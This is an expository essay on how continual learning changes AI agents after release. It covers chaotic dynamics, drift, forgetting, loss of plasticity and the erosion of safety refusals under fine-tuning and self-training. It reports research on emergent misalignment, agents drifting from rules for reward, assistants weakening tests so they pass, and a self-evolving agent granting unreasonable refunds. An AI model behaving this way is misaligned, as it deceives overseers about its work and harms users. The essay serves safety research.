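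Wen and Huang (2026) added a fourth rule in *Speed-driven plasticity tunes chaotic fluctuations*. Each weight changes in proportion to the rate of change of the receiving unit's activation multiplied by the sending unit's output. Chaos again began at g = 1, regardless of the strength or speed of learning. Above that value, what the chaos looked like depended on the sign of the rule.

| Learning rule | What changes a weight | Onset of chaos | Effect on activity |
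|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, gradual (Clark and Abbott) | Joint activity of two units | At g = 1, but strong learning can sustain chaos below it | Slower |
| Hebbian, instant (Du and Huang) | Joint activity of two units | Abrupt and below g = 1 if k is above about 0.8 | Higher at the onset |
| Feedback (Du and Huang) | A signal sent back from the network's output | At g = 1 | Weaker fluctuations |
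| Homeostatic (Du and Huang) | The gap between a unit's output and a target level | At g = 1 | Weaker fluctuations if the target is high |
| Speed-driven (Wen and Huang) | How fast the receiving unit is moving | At g = 1 | Slower or oscillating, depending on the sign |

The value g = 1 appears so often because near silence the activations are tiny, and so are the weight changes they cause. Those changes affect the activations by the product of two tiny numbers, which is too small to alter whether a slight disturbance fades. So none of the five rules changes the stability of the silent state, and any difference learning makes comes through states far from silence. A tester who only slightly disturbed a quiet network would miss any such difference, even with learning switched on.

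Activity can also freeze without any change in the weights. Huang and Huang (2025), in *Freezing chaos without synaptic plasticity*, kept all the weights fixed and added a term that feeds each unit's influence on its neighbours back to that unit. In networks with g between 1 and about 8, this nearly stopped the chaotic activity, and removing the term restarted it. If an agent's activity settles when its developers switch something off, they still have to establish that the weight changes were responsible.

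### When the snapshot looks worse than the agent

A test of a snapshot can also give a false alarm, because learning can turn a chaotic network into a stable one. Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, simulated 5,000 units with fixed random connections at g = 1.3, in the chaotic range. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' activity, and every unit receives this output as input. Learning changes only the weights in this sum. They change in proportion to the error, which is the difference between the output and a constant target, and more slowly than the activations.

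At first the output fluctuates around zero. As learning raises it, the feedback becomes a steady input to all the units, and the chaotic fluctuations weaken. They stop when the output reaches 20% of the target, and after that the output rises smoothly. An evaluator who took a snapshot before learning began would correctly report chaos, but would be wrong to expect the agent to still be chaotic a little later.

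Vaidya's theory predicts the output level at which the chaos ends, and this level does not depend on the learning rate. The time at which the chaos ends is harder to predict, because the time before the output began to rise varied considerably across 33 simulated runs, while the theory describes an infinitely large network and gives only one curve. When Vaidya shifted the runs so that their rises coincided, their average followed the curve closely.

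Freezing the weights can even create a lasting behaviour that the system would have lost if it had kept learning. In *Learning limit cycles via Hebbian synaptic plasticity*, Fournier, Spallanzani and Urbani (2026) drove a chaotic network with a periodic signal while its weights learned, then removed the signal and stopped the learning at the same time. If both the signal and the learning had been strong enough, the network kept oscillating indefinitely, with a period close but not identical to the signal's.

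When the researchers removed the signal and let learning continue, the oscillation faded after a time. If they stopped the learning before the oscillation had faded, the snapshot oscillated forever, but in the case they examined, a later snapshot came to rest. An evaluator with the early snapshot would report a permanent oscillation, although it was temporary in the learning network. Fournier and colleagues compare their procedure to test-time training in language models.

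### From random networks to trained agents

A single counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that an agent is stable if every snapshot of it is stable, and random networks provide one. The counterexample doesn't depend on finely tuned parameters, because freezable chaos occurs across a whole region of values of g and k and in more than one kind of model. Anyone who wants to infer a learning agent's stability from its snapshots therefore needs an additional argument about that agent's learning rule.

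These results do not show that any coding assistant is in such a region. There is no agreed way to measure g or k for a trained language model, and the networks described here differ from language models in almost every respect. They mostly run without inputs that change over time, and only Vaidya's has a task, which is to learn to hold a constant output. Vaidya leaves both learning in the recurrent connections and continual learning to future work. Du and Huang point out that fully connected networks with normally distributed weights are unrealistic even as models of the brain.

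The speeds also differ. At p = 2.5, weights and activations change on nearly the same timescale, whereas Cursor's Composer goes through entire work sessions between updates. In Clark and Abbott's model, slow, weak learning has little effect because the fluctuations average out before the weights respond, which supports the sceptic's view. But slow, strong learning can behave differently. In a simulation of 800 units with parameters fixed at g = 2, k = 1.1 and p = 45, the network alternated between a fast state, in which learning hardly mattered, and a slow one, in which the activity followed the learned weights.

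The evidence so far gives little reason to rely on training to make networks more predictable than random ones. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) compared 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks, such as remembering a switch's position or producing a sine wave. Networks that performed similarly on the same task could differ greatly in their internal dynamics. Good performance is therefore weak evidence about how a network's activity behaves, even before the network starts to learn in use. Theorists have begun to study more structured networks. For example, *DMFT analysis of Hopfield network with plasticity* (2026) applies dynamical mean-field theory to a classic type of network that stores given patterns in its weights.

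An agent with chaotic activations can still behave well. It could write correct code by a slightly different route each time, while a stable agent could settle into a harmful habit. The two-variable example is closer to what would worry a developer, because its weight moves steadily in one direction while each snapshot looks healthy.

Clark and Abbott's method is easier to apply to language models than their numerical results are. To measure the Lyapunov exponent, they ran a network, disturbed it slightly and recorded how quickly the disturbed and undisturbed versions moved apart, with the weights free to change in both. A developer could take two copies of an assistant that differ by a single early correction, give them identical work afterwards and measure how quickly they drift apart, then repeat the test with learning switched off. If the copies drift apart only when they learn, testing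 the snapshot alone would miss the instability.

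## How the learning rule sets long-run behaviour

The released weights determine a learning agent's initial behaviour, but how that behaviour changes depends on the learning rule and the agent's experience. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) defines a learning rule as a function that takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations and returns a policy, a way of choosing actions (strictly, it returns a probability for each possible policy). On this definition, the released agent is what the function returns for an empty history.

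Some learning rules bring a system to the same state from different starting points. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) describes a walking robot whose controller changes its weights as it moves. When the updates were infrequent, or when the rule averaged activity over a long period, the weights settled at one configuration and returned to it after a collision. Such a configuration is an attractor, a state that the system approaches from nearby states and then stays near. Although infrequent updates made the weights more stable, they also made the robot perform worse.

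### Two copies, two kinds of feedback

Suppose a developer releases two copies of a coding assistant with identical weights. One learns from the programmer's approval, and the other learns from whether tests pass. A programmer reports a bug and blames the wrong file. At release, each copy accepts this diagnosis half the time and corrects it half the time. The percentages below are invented.

| Answer | Programmer approves | Tests pass |
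|---|---|---|
| Accepts the wrong diagnosis | 59% | 30% |
| Corrects it | 54% | 60% |

Let q be the probability of accepting the diagnosis, and let s = ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 0 at release. The simplest reinforcement learning rule changes s after every answer:

s ← s + η r (a − q)

Here r is 1 if the answer earned the reward and 0 if not, and a is 1 if the assistant accepted the diagnosis and 0 if it corrected it. The average change is η q(1 − q) times the reward rate for accepting minus the reward rate for correcting. With η = 0.08, this is 0.08 × 0.25 × 0.05 = +0.001 per update for the copy that learns from approval, and −0.006 for the copy that learns from tests. The first copy slowly becomes more agreeable and the second more willing to contradict, although no evaluation of their snapshots at release could distinguish them. Test results are also an unsafe signal, because an agent can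 make tests pass by weakening them.

Behdin and colleagues give examples of learning signals in use: user engagement for recommendation systems, completed trips for ride-sharing, and accepted suggestions for coding assistants. After learning from acceptances, Cursor's autocomplete made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted rose by 28%. Cursor wanted this change, but the same mechanism can also reinforce behaviour nobody wants. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that follow rules at first but drift away from them when breaking the rules repeatedly earns more reward.

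### Push and noise

For the copy that learns from approval, each update changes s by +0.04, −0.04 or nothing, with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is much larger than the average change of 0.001. We can therefore split each update into a constant push of 0.001 and noise of about 0.03 in either direction. After n updates, the push adds up to 0.001n, while the noise partly cancels out and typically totals only 0.03√n.

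| Updates | Total push | Typical total noise | Copies that have moved against the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 900 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3 | 0.04% |

The two are equal when 0.001n = 0.03√n, so √n = 30 and n = 900. A trial of 100 updates could easily fail to detect the push, because more than a third of copies would have become less agreeable by then. At one update every five hours, the fastest pace that Cursor reports for Composer, 900 updates would take about six months.

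Testers could save time by running many copies. The average of 100 independent copies after 100 updates is 0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.03, so it shows the push as clearly as one copy does after 10,000 updates. This works only if the push stays the same over all 10,000 updates.

### What an anchor changes

An anchor of strength 0.01 removes one hundredth of the accumulated displacement x at each update:

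x ← x + 0.001 + noise − 0.01x

With the anchor, the average displacement levels off at 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, where the anchor cancels the push, and it gets halfway there in 69 updates. The variance V of the accumulated noise also levels off, at the value where V = 0.99²V + 0.03². This gives V ≈ 0.045, or a standard deviation of about 0.21. Without the anchor, the average displacement after 10,000 updates was 10 and the standard deviation was 3.

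The anchor limits the effect of the push but does not remove it, and doubling the push still doubles the average displacement. An anchor also limits learning that the developer wants. The copy that learns from test results would stop near −0.6 and still accept the wrong diagnosis more than a third of the time. The right strength for an anchor therefore depends on what the agent is supposed to learn, as well as on safety.

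All these numbers assume a constant push, independent noise of constant size, and experience that does not depend on how the agent has changed. The push is not constant even in this example, because as q approaches 1, the assistant rarely corrects anyone, so the rule has few corrections to compare and the push weakens. Under the average push alone, s would reach about 3.5 rather than 10 after 10,000 updates, and the assistant would accept the wrong diagnosis 97% of the time. Real noise is also rarely independent. If ten consecutive updates came from one project and shared the same noise, the push would need 9,000 updates to catch up with the noise. A push can also grow with displacement and become stronger than the anchor, as in the earlier example with one activation and one weight.

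### Published models of drift

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a model of alignment drift as diffusion. An agent's behaviour moves away from its initial state at a rate proportional to the variance of its experience. Simulations suggest significant divergence after about 1,000 interactions, which Chu treats as an order-of-magnitude estimate. In the terms used here, the model has noise but no push, and noise alone adds 0.0009 to the variance of the displacement with each update. The model would therefore miss most of the displacement shown in the table after 10,000 updates.

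Chu attributes the model to Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, but the main text of that paper contains no diffusion process or simulations, so it doesn't support the figure of 1,000. Lam and colleagues write about stored text, not weights. In their example, an agent repeatedly summarizes its notes until "I like mild spicy food" becomes a love of very spicy food. If each rewriting adds an error of at most ε, T rewritings add at most Tε. Restoring the notes from an unalterable log every N steps limits the drift to about Nε, plus any error left by the restoration.

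This limit assumes the worst case, in which every error points the same way. With ε = 0.03, the limit after 900 steps is 27, while errors of that size in random directions would typically add up to 0.9.

*Drift No More?* (2025) has a model closer to the anchored one. It measures the divergence D between a model and a reference over a conversation:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − δ(t)

Here g is a systematic tendency that can reduce D when D is large, and δ is the effect of corrections such as reminders. In the experiments, divergence fluctuated around a limited level instead of growing with every turn. The weights were fixed, so this result applies to drift within a conversation, not drift through learning.

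*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models alignment without noise, as a number τ between 0 and 1. Human verification T raises τ and a drift pressure P lowers it, so that dτ/dt = T(1 − τ) − Pτ. Alignment settles at T/(T + P), which is one half if T and P are equal. Without verification, it decays exponentially to zero.

*A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality* (2025) makes the more alarming prediction that a model's bias can undergo runaway growth, but its formula does not support this. The formula gives the push on the bias's severity x as αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ, where the first term represents bias reinforcing itself, the second represents alignment training, and γ is a baseline. If α is larger than β, the paper predicts runaway growth above x = (α − β)/(α + β). But with α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 0, the push is positive below x = 2/3 and negative above it, so severity levels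 off at 2/3.

### Same objective, different path

Two developers can choose the same reward and still end up with different agents, because a learning rule has other settings, such as the step size. If the anchor is part of the loss, halving the step size halves the push, the noise and the anchor. The average displacement remains 0.1, but the spread falls from 0.21 to 0.15. Batch size, the number of examples in each update, affects only the noise. Averaging four independent examples halves the noise and reduces the spread from 0.21 to about 0.11.

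The optimizer, the part of the learning rule that turns gradients into steps, also stores information about past gradients, such as the momentum described earlier. With β = 0.9, momentum keeps moving the weights after feedback stops, by about as much as nine more ordinary updates would. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps a running average of squared gradients and divides each step by the square root of that average. The average is small after a period of small gradients. If large, consistent gradients then arrive, Adam's usual settings produce steps that peak at more than six times their normal size.

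The order of experience also affects where the weights end up. Suppose an agent uses a single weight w for task A, with loss ½(w − 1)², and task B, with loss ½(w + 1)². The total loss is lowest at w = 0. If the agent alternates between the tasks in small steps, w stays near 0. If it masters A and then trains only on B, w ends at −1, where the loss on A is 2. In the opposite order, w ends at +1.

Replay, which mixes old examples into new training, changes this result. If a fifth of the examples in the second phase come from A, the weight stops at −0.6, and the loss on A is 1.28. When the second phase is short, the final weight also depends on the step size η. Starting from w = 1, 50 updates on B take the weight to −0.99 with η = 0.1, but only to 0.21 with η = 0.01.

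### Catastrophic forgetting

The move from +1 to −1 is a small example of catastrophic forgetting, which *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines as a sharp decline in performance on previous tasks when a model trains on new ones. Unlike a single weight, a large network may well have room for both tasks. But the gradient of the new task's loss contains no information about the old task, so training on it doesn't steer the weights towards values that work for both. Behdin and colleagues accordingly attribute forgetting to the chosen learning method rather than to the problem it has to solve.

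Chen and colleagues compare three families of remedies for forgetting. Replay counters it most directly but requires storing old data, which may be private. Regularization penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks and needs little storage. Separate modules, such as the adapters in Macaron V1, leave the original weights alone but reduce transfer between tasks. In the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan tests another possibility, that a model able to infer its task from context might change its weights in a more targeted way.

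Forgetting can happen through a few large updates or many small ones. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, call the first collision and the second erosion. They estimate how learning one token changes the log-probability of another by multiplying the step size by the inner product of the two tokens' gradients. If the result is negative, learning the new token makes the old behaviour less likely.

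Collisions come from examples that contradict a confident prediction. Ren and colleagues detect them with a score that they call token energy:

E = 1 − 2π(y) + Σπ²

where π(y) is the model's probability for the correct token and the sum runs over all tokens. If the model gives 95% to one token and 1% to the correct one, E is about 1.9, close to its maximum of 2. Skipping tokens with E above 1.5 or 1.8 reduced collisions and changed the score on the new task, a set of school mathematics problems, by at most 2.6 percentage points. Skipping everything above 1.0 prevented much of the learning. High-energy tokens are common when a model trains on text from elsewhere and rare when it trains on its own answers, which is how Ren and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning.

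Erosion is the form the push takes in a real language model. A model trained on written-out solutions to mathematics problems gradually stopped answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Each update made an opening such as "To solve this" only slightly more likely, so skipping high-energy tokens barely helped. Putting the mathematics answers in a different format from the multiple-choice questions did help, and the model still learned the mathematics. A monitor that looks only for unusually large updates would catch collisions but miss erosion. Separate experiments are needed to test whether refusals erode in the same way.

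### Loss of plasticity

An agent can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In the best-known demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an image-recognition network on a long series of tasks. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the tasks did not get harder. On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some step sizes it did worse.

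In another experiment, the network learned 100 kinds of object, five at a time, and kept training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 kinds it began to do worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The clearest evidence that the learning rule is responsible comes from a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk on an unchanging floor. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Dohare and colleagues then added a slight pull of the weights towards zero and a method called continual backpropagation, which occasionally gives the least-used units new random weights. In one of their image networks, continual backpropagation replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 updates.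 With both changes, the robot kept improving for all 50 million steps. Three popular techniques, Adam, dropout and normalization, made the loss of plasticity worse.

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) suggests, on theoretical grounds, that randomness helps because early tasks can drive the weights into a region that gradient descent cannot leave by itself. However, in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), continual backpropagation generally failed to beat the unmodified algorithm on simulated robots in continually changing environments, where stability appeared to be the greater problem.

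The 2024 experiments changed tasks abruptly, which probably exaggerated the loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) blended each task into the next and found much less loss on four benchmarks. Gradual change does not eliminate the loss, however. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) found it even in small language models trained on an unchanging mixture of eight languages.

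Their main experiment presented the languages one at a time, with 5 billion tokens each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and the researchers measured how quickly it learned. All models, from 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting those that represent the vocabulary), eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The larger ones first improved, the largest by more than 1.5%. The researchers reset the optimizer before every task, so its old memory cannot explain the decline. They fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

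T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks and P the number of weights. Ten times as many weights delay the decline by a factor of about 6.7. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, about 9 trillion. Both numbers extrapolate well beyond the models tested.

If they are roughly right, a personal copy that learned from 10 million tokens a day would need almost 500 years to reach even the lower figure. But training before release also counts. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite earlier work in which billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training, so an agent might already have lost some plasticity by release.

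Ren and colleagues found a decline much sooner, but only on certain tasks. As a model trained on about 100 million tokens of medical abstracts, it became slower to learn mathematics, programming and general question answering, but not slower to learn more medicine. They traced part of the problem to the readout, the final matrix that turns activations into scores for each token. All error signals pass back through this matrix, and after the medical training it transmitted those from the non-medical tasks more weakly. Restoring the original readout recovered some of the lost ability.

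Stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, is a simpler remedy. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) showed that it helps a model learn later, even though the model does worse in its initial training. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, however, rather than towards their released values as an anchor does. At the settings Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used for their largest model, a weight that received no gradient during one language's 9,537 updates would shrink by about 60%. A developer who uses weight decay to keep an agent able to learn may therefore weaken behaviour that the agent had at release but doesn't use in its current work.

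## What further training does to safety behaviour

Refusing harmful requests is a behaviour of this kind. A coding assistant that spends months fixing bugs is rarely asked to write a computer virus, so its work gives it little practice in refusing. To find out whether further training weakens refusals, researchers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests before and after it. HarmBench and AdvBench are two widely used lists. Researchers measure the share of requests that the model fulfils (the attack success rate) or declines (the refusal rate).

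### Erosion under harmless data

The first studies looked at a single round of fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that as few as ten examples could compromise a model's safety and that harmless datasets could weaken it too (cited in Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, 2026). The effect of harmless data can be severe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that 66.0% of attacks on LLaMA2-7B, a model with safety training, succeeded after it was trained on school mathematics problems, and 46.4% succeeded after it was trained on code.

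A learning agent would do one job after another, so experiments with several rounds of training come closer to its situation. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two models on medicine, law and programming in turn. Each subject had 5,000 examples, which the models went through three times at 16 examples per update, for about 2,800 updates in total. Bach and colleagues trained their models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, with one pass through each dataset and 32 examples per update.

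| Study | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety score (higher is safer) | 91.4 | 43.6 |
| Guo and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Safety score (higher is safer) | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| Bach and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success rate, AdvBench | 2.1% | 36.7% |
| Bach and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Attack success rate, AdvBench | 3.2% | 44.2% |

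The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size. The safety score of Guo and colleagues averages refusal, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, so refusal explains only part of the fall. The starting average of 91.4 is also surprisingly high, since it requires a truthfulness score of at least 74%. Bach and colleagues measured 38% to 50% on the same benchmark in newer models after fine-tuning, although the two teams may have scored it differently. The "after" figures from Bach and colleagues are averages over the four stages of training, and the rates varied widely between stages.

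The order of the tasks also matters. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained a Mistral and a Llama model on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders, with 936 updates per task. Both models ended up less safe than they began, and much of the variation depended on which task came last. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also cite an experiment in which task training did more damage after safety training than before it. An agent that keeps learning after release always follows the more damaging order, because its safety training comes before release.

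Safety training is probably fragile partly because it mainly changes the first few words of an answer, as later work by Qi and colleagues suggests. If an update makes the model slightly less likely to open with "I can't" and slightly more likely to open with "Here is", the rest of the answer tends to match the opening. This resembles the erosion that Ren and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests.

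Some harmless training examples weaken a model's safety behaviour far more than others. From a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions, Bach and colleagues picked the 3,000 with the largest gradients and, separately, the 3,000 with gradients closest to the median in size. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the first group raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training it on the second raised the rate only to 5.8%. The large gradients came mostly from questions with very short correct answers, which clashed with the model's wordy style. A developer who screens the training data for dangerous content would not flag these examples.

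### Safety basins and elasticity

Bach and colleagues build on two ideas from 2024 about why safety is fragile. The first is the safety basin, which ShengYun Peng and colleagues found by shifting a model's weights without any training. Take the released weights θ, choose a random direction d, move the weights a distance α along it, and measure the attack success rate S:

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

The attack success rate stays low for small α, then jumps past a certain distance. The safety basin is the connected region around the released weights in which the rate stays below a chosen threshold. The VISAGE score measures the basin's size as 100 minus the average attack success rate over many random shifts, leaving out those where safety fails completely. Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.5 at release, so attacks on the shifted copies succeeded 21.5% of the time on average. After the model trained on 3,000 randomly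 chosen harmless instructions, its score was 57.0. The training had therefore brought the model closer to the edge of the basin, a change that an ordinary safety test would understate because it is run only at the current weights.

The name "safety basin" is misleading to readers who know dynamical systems theory, where a basin is the set of starting states that lead to the same attractor. Nothing in a safety basin pulls the weights back towards the released version. Bach and colleagues suggest that many small updates might stay inside the basin while a single large one leaves it. This is plausible if the updates are mostly noise, but if nothing keeps the weights near their released values, small updates in a consistent direction would eventually move them out of the basin too. Training also doesn't move weights in random directions, so the distance to the edge along random directions may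 be a poor guide to how soon a learning agent will reach it.

The second idea, elasticity, does involve a pull. Jiaming Ji and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour, the behaviour it learned from large amounts of text before any safety training. They compare each dataset D that the model has learned from to a spring with the force

F ∝ |D| × ΔKL(p ‖ p_D)

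Here |D| is the size of the dataset, and ΔKL is the change in the divergence between the model's output probabilities, p, and those of the dataset, p_D. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and safety training used 10 million (both invented numbers), the pretraining spring is a million times stiffer than the safety spring. When new training disturbs the model, the stiffer spring should pull it back towards the pretraining distribution.

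Catastrophic forgetting and elasticity would both explain a loss of safety behaviour, but only elasticity predicts what behaviour will replace it. If elasticity holds, testers can use the pretrained model from before safety training to preview how a learning agent will behave after it has lost its refusals.

There is suggestive evidence that training on examples with large gradients moves a safety-trained model back towards its pretrained version. When Bach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on such examples, its outputs ended up closer to those of the pretrained model (a divergence of 0.14) than to those of the safety-trained one (0.25). After training on examples with median gradients, the two divergences were about equal, at 0.18 and 0.17. LLaMA-3.1-8B also moved towards its pretrained version when trained on examples with large gradients, but it remained much closer to the safety-trained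 one. In the last layer, large gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights slightly more than moderate ones did, but in the middle layers there was no difference.

The spring is also only an analogy for the pull towards pretrained behaviour. The loss in ordinary fine-tuning contains no pretraining data, so this pull isn't part of the learning rule, as an anchor would be. It can come only from how new examples interact with what the weights already contain, and it may be strong for one kind of work and absent for another.

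### Narrow training that spreads

Training on one subject can also change behaviour on subjects absent from the data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers to ordinary programming requests that contained hidden security flaws. The models became broadly misaligned and gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, while models trained on matched control data did not. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports, using only a very small adapter.

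Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and also tested whether good data can undo the damage. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, with about 700 updates in each phase. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model grade the answers. Misalignment rose sharply in the first phase. It fell after only 40 safe examples and stayed low even when training on risky advice resumed.

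This looked like a quick and lasting cure, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the apparent cure disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. But they did reproduce the effect, so their results cast more doubt on the cure than on emergent misalignment itself.

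A standard test of harmful requests gave no strong signal of emergent misalignment. A model with this problem gives bad answers to innocent questions, but its responses to harmful ones hardly change. The fine-tuning studies on harmless data found the opposite pattern, so a developer who repeats tests with only one type of question during learning could miss the other kind of change.

Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that it is predicted by the strength of an activation pattern they call a toxic persona. On this account, the model learns from insecure code to play a malicious character, and it keeps playing that character when it answers every other question. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in the activations of separately fine-tuned models and used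 directions from one model to suppress misalignment in another. But similar activations can come from different parts of a network. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations rely on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It also cites a finding that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment, which would help explain the spread, since gradient descent tends to reach the easier solution.

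Rao and colleagues summarize the extension most relevant to coding assistants, which is by Taylor and colleagues. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of harmless tasks went on to misbehave in other settings. A coding assistant that earns reward by weakening tests could therefore learn to misbehave outside programming too.

The best-documented case in a widely used product is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in mentions of goblins by the company's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

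The cause was a reward meant to encourage playful language. OpenAI compared answers to the same problem and found that this reward favoured those with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The developers had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. Some of the model's answers then became training data, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

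None of these models learned during use. People trained each version, could compare it with the last, and had the complete training records. They still took months, from the first check in November to the following March, to trace a habit that anyone could find with a word search. A word search would not find a gradual change in honesty or caution.

### Agents that train on their own experience

In self-training, a model generates its own problems or answers and learns from the results. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) applied two such methods to three models with 1 to 4 billion weights, for 500 updates of 32 examples each. Neither method rewarded or penalized anything related to safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested several models that other teams had already self-trained. These included the Absolute Zero models, which invent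 programming problems and solve them, and SEAgent, which operates a computer and chooses new exercises based on its recent failures.

| Study | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Three small models | Refusal rate, AdvBench | 96–99% | 70–75% |
| Shao and colleagues | Absolute Zero, 7 billion weights | Safe answers, HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Shao and colleagues | Absolute Zero, 14 billion weights | Safe answers, HarmBench | 64.8% | 57.0% |
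| Shao and colleagues | Absolute Zero Coder, 7 billion weights | Refusal to write risky code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Shao and colleagues | SEAgent, 7 billion weights | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |

Safety behaviour declined gradually. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, refusals fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 updates and then levelled off. Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 updates, tested it every ten, and found that its safety declined steadily. The self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. SEAgent at first refused to make a video meant to frighten people on social media, but it made one after self-training.

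Shao and colleagues' results have two weaknesses. The Absolute Zero models started from versions with little safety training, which gave unsafe answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests before any self-training. And *SEABench* (2026) objects that lower average safety after self-training doesn't show that self-training caused any particular failure. This objection is weaker for the model updates than for the other parts of the study, because the repeated tests show safety falling as training goes on, and Liu and colleagues found the same decline in models that began with almost perfect refusal.

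Other well-known results on "self-evolving" agents involve no change in the weights. Shao and colleagues had an agent, built on a model with 480 billion weights, summarize its own work on software problems for three rounds. When the agent could read these summaries, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. In a simulated customer service job, another agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. One stored memory was enough to cause this collapse, whereas the damage from weight updates built up over many steps.

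*Alignment Tipping Process* also keeps the weights fixed and adds a record of past rewards to the prompt. A model with 4 billion weights had learned to use a calculation tool for hard problems. After five rounds in which it was rewarded for skipping the tool on easy problems, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. This is more a loss of good working habits than of safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses a similar design with fixed weights to study how memories of harmless tasks affect an agent's response to harmful ones. A developer can reverse such changes by deleting the text, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a model's weights are trained on the same experience.

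### When safety survives

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer (for example, by running the code), can leave safety intact. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), models trained this way on common mathematics and programming tasks maintained their safety on five benchmarks of adversarial requests. The paper also derives limits on how far safety can drift when the learning rule penalizes divergence from the original model. The result is consistent with Ren and colleagues' finding that models forget less when they train on their own answers than on text from other sources.

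Absolute Zero also learns from answers that a program can check, and it became less safe. The difference may come from the self-invented problems, the weaker starting models or how strongly each method kept the model to its original behaviour. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, it is too broad to conclude that verifiable rewards are safe.

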